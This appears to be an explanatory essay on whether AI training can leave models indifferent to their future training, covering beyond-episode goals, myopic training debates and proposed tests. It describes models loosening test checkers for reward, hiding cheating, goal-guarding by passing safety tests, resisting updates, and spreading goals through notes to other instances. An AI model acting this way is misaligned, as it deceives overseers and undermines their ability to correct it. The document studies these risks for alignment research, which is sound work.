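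Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several goals that would lead a model to perform equally well in training. The model might want reward for the whole episode, reinforcement of its current action alone, or continued deployment. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an episode, and in that case a model that wants reward for the whole episode behaves just like one that wants only its current action reinforced. The article suggests using MONA to produce the narrower goal, since approval can reward each action separately. A model with that goal might be safer, because a single action is unlikely to be enough to seize power.

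The coding agent's behaviour is just as ambiguous. In the table, "raw grades" means the rewards the checker gives, including those from loosened tests.

| What the model cares about | What it does in training | What it does if it expects no further updates |
|---|---|---|
| The path-specific objective | Refactors | Refactors |
| Good code for later users | Refactors | Refactors |
| Raw grades in every episode, pursued openly | Loosens the checker | Loosens the checker |
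| Raw grades in every episode, pursued only when safe | Refactors | Loosens the checker |

Training puts strong pressure only on the model that openly pursues raw grades, which loses 0.6 of path-specific value whenever it loosens the checker. The model that cares about later users is harmless in this example, but it isn't indifferent to training. If it expected an update to make it a worse programmer, it would have a reason to resist that update.

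### Where beyond-episode goals come from

Carlsmith defines a beyond-episode goal as one that extends past the incentivized episode. For example, a model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes might instead learn to want as many as possible over all time, which would lead to much the same behaviour during those ten minutes. Similarly, some people care about the next trillion years, even though evolution never selected for caring about them.

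Carlsmith doubts that goals come with time limits by default, which is one reason to expect goals that extend past the episode. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still aim to solve it after the time is up. Even if a model learns a time limit, it may learn it in tokens or simulated steps, which don't translate neatly into calendar time, so the limit could extend past the episode once the model works in the real world.

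The main reason for doubt is that a model acting on these goals often gives up reward. If the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would get no marks. Developers can create such conflicts deliberately, by offering the gold-coin model more coins later in exchange for fewer now and training it not to accept. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model has situational awareness, that is, before it knows it is a model in training and understands how training works. After that, a model that wants coins over all time might turn down the offer because accepting would reveal its goal and lead developers to change that goal. Behaving well to keep training from changing one's goals is called goal-guarding.

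Training might also create a long-term goal because goal-guarding earns reward. Carlsmith is unsure whether gradient descent could create such a goal, since it makes tiny changes that each have to improve the reward. No tiny change to the brain of someone who mainly wants to spend time with their family would make them devote their life to the distant future. But intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable. For example, people wrongly doubted that eyes could evolve.

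### Short-term rewards for long-term usefulness

Training can produce long-term goals more directly if the feedback rewards actions for their expected long-term effects. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants a model to increase its profits over several years. The company can't wait years to give each reward, so it rewards actions that look likely to raise long-term profit. The model may learn to please whoever makes that judgement. But if the judgement is good enough, the model may do best by pursuing long-term profit. It would then have a beyond-episode goal, even though it received every reward within the episode.

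MONA's approval is feedback of this kind, and so is a path-specific objective that credits the refactor for its later benefits. An objective that favours lasting work can therefore teach a model to care about lasting results, which gives it a reason to care who does the work next and with what weights. Blocking the path through the weights removes the credit for influencing them, but the model can still work out that its weights affect something it has learned to value.

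Carlsmith adds that forecasts make it harder to tell which long-term goal a model has learned. An overseer may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm other people. An overseer who waited three years and based the reward on what had happened could check for that harm. Longer episodes are also risky because they give a model practice in planning far ahead, though they still don't directly pressure it to care about anything after the episode ends.

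### The dispute over myopic training

Training that ignores later rewards is called myopic. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note in their paper on MONA, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned its value in 2020. One argument is mathematical. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be an overseer's approval of action *a* in state *s*. For every such function there is an ordinary reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

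under which *M* is exactly the total that an optimal agent can expect after taking *a*. This is the standard equation for that total, rearranged. An agent trained myopically on *M* and an agent trained on the whole future of *R* therefore have the same best policy.

In the coding example, MONA's totals were 1.2 for the refactor, 0.8 for the patch and 0.6 for loosening the checker. The second grades that follow these actions are 0.9, 0.3 and 1.0. With γ = 1, subtracting the second grades from the totals gives equivalent first rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and −0.4.

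One reply is that the equivalent reward would have to subtract in advance whatever the agent will gain from loose tests, and nobody would write that reward without already knowing the approvals. Defenders of myopic training also argue that small errors in a simple reward often encourage an agent to seize resources or resist correction, while small errors in approval seldom do, because an overseer can disapprove of such steps when the agent proposes them. The equivalence also fails if the agent can influence the feedback, because only ordinary training then rewards it for setting up later chances to tamper with that feedback.

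The critics answer that to approve a capable agent's actions, the overseer has to forecast their results, and so may still be open to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and the whole book contains propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest in some detail, and may be swayed by the imagined propaganda. A vague forecast would avoid this, but might not be detailed enough to judge a good complex plan.

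One possible solution is to reward the agent for matching what the overseer would have done, so that nobody has to judge the consequences of the agent's own output. Another is to make the overseer more capable than the agent, for instance by giving it AI assistants. Neither would be easy to do with an agent that is useful because it has ideas its overseers wouldn't have had.

Both sides largely agree that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking, which is the point that matters most for indifference. To predict which action the overseer will approve of, a model may need to reason about effects years away, and nothing in the training stops it from caring about those effects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues similarly warn that if developers have given a model a lasting character, it may pursue tricks that MONA training never encouraged.

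### Reward in this episode or in later ones

Even a model that cares only about reward may care about reward in later episodes. A 2026 analysis considers how likely this is. Text about AI usually refers to a model by name, as a single entity, and developers often train all of a model's instances to have the same character. A model that learns to seek reward may therefore seek it for every instance that shares its weights. In one experiment, researchers asked a model to write a prompt for a detector of reward exploitation. The model wrote a faulty prompt, although nobody would use the detector in that episode. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had trained the model to exploit its rewards.

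Training works against these wider goals when episodes affect one another. For example, developers may train a model to confess, in a separate episode, to any cheating in its previous task. A model that wants to protect future rewards will hide the cheating and lose the reward for confessing. An instance that neglects its own part of a shared codebase to help another instance will also get a lower grade. Caring about later reward is also so similar to caring about present reward that a small change in the weights might turn one into the other. Because later reward is easy to get during training, a model that wants it is more tempted to act in ways that reveal its goal than a model that wants something training can't offer.

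Other considerations favour a model that wants later reward and guards its goals. Such a model has a reason to pass safety tests, because it wants future versions of itself to run. To earn reward, it must already understand how its overseers work, which also helps it avoid detection. After deployment, it could also spread its goals by writing notes that other instances read.

The analysis gives tentative odds for models deployed in the near future, assuming that they seek reward in one of these ways:

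| Goal | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode only | 55% |
| Reward in later episodes too, with goal-guarding | 25% |
| Reward in later episodes too, without goal-guarding | 20% |

These odds are a personal judgement and exclude models that don't seek reward. They still include a 45% chance of goals that extend beyond the episode. Narrow goals are rated more likely partly because near-future models are expected to be poor at goal-guarding and training episodes are expected to interact.

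That last expectation poses a problem for path-specific objectives. Filling in the log and the later weights from a comparison run isolates the episodes from each other in the reward calculation. This removes the reward for helping later instances, but it can also remove the loss of reward that would have weakened a wish to help them. Developers could restore that loss by adding tasks, like the confessions, in which an instance loses reward now if it protects later ones.

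### Goals that survive later training

Path-specific training would normally start from a model that has already had other training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to goals learned earlier. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then went through a second stage of training with a different object. Each stage lasted three million steps. They then put 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

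The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would prefer in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and they valued the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

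To predict these preferences, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change them. An object with features φ has the value φ·*Sw*, where the matrix *S* describes how readily the agent learns each feature and which features it confuses. If a training stage runs to completion with no other object in the maze, it changes *w* to

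$$w' = w + \frac{\tau^{-1}-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi,$$

where $\tau^{-1}$ is the value at which the agent wants the goal enough for training to stop.

A simplified case shows why old goals persist. Suppose the agent learns all features equally well and confuses none, every feature starts with a value of 0, and training stops when the values of the goal's features add up to 2. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 1 each. If the next goal is a black ring, training raises black and ring to 1 and leaves red and cross unchanged. If the next goal is a black cross, cross already contributes 1, so training adds only 0.5 to each of the two features. Black ends at 0.5 instead of the 1 it would have reached without the first stage. Training makes the smallest change needed to learn the new goal, and it leaves old values in place if they don't interfere.

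The method used one set of 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, and it predicted preferences better than a version that used only the last stage of training. When Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences.

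The experiments used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent, and the goals were coloured shapes, so they don't show how a language model's concern for later episodes would develop. But they give reason to doubt that a final stage of path-specific training would erase such a concern, especially if acting on it didn't reduce the model's reward.

### Whether the goal lasts outside training

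A model that is indifferent to its future training when it is first deployed may not stay indifferent. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that short-sighted goals may be unstable in deployment. "Reward in this episode" may have no clear meaning when nobody is grading, which could prompt the model to reconsider what it wants. An unusually ambitious task might also give one instance a long-term goal, which that instance could pass to others through shared memory. In the plan for the three-week refactor, the working notes are an allowed path, so they could carry such a goal from week to week.

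Developers can respond by monitoring what instances write to each other and by continuing to train the model on its deployment work. People disagree about how far goals from graded training carry over to other settings. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, one side points out that a model that always sought reward would be far more annoying and less useful than the models people use every day. The other side objects that this argument relies too much on personal experience, and that other users report worse behaviour.

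### A test for indifference

Watching the coding agent refactor can't show which goal it has, because several goals would lead it to refactor. A test has to change what the model believes about later training while keeping its present reward the same. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues more generally that if a model takes account of how people oversee it, a behavioural test must give it such counterfactual beliefs.

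Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a related test by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers train a model further on synthetic documents so that it believes its grader's preferences conflict with those of users or developers, then measure whose preferences it follows. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. These versions often followed the grader's preferences, and did so more as training went on. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit rewards raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33% to 86%.

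This test measures whether a model follows its grader, but developers could adapt it to measure indifference. They would take two equally good ways of formatting a log and train two copies of the model on different documents. One copy would learn that the next update will preserve its current goals if it uses the first format and change them if it uses the second. The other copy would learn the reverse. An indifferent model would choose each format equally often, whichever documents it had read. By the same rule of thumb as before, detecting a shift from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 trials per copy.

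If the choices did differ, developers could reduce the reward for choosing the favoured format and measure how large a reduction it takes for the model to stop choosing it. They should also run the test on a model trained from the same starting point with ordinary rewards, to see whether the path-specific objective made any difference.

A model that guards its goals may suspect a test and choose at random. Developers would first need to check that the model believed the documents, then repeat the test while varying whether it thinks anyone will see its choice. Redwood Research discusses a more direct "honest test", in which developers give the model real control over its weights and training inside an isolated container and see what it does. The model may not trust the offer, and training it on the results may only teach it to trust such offers less.
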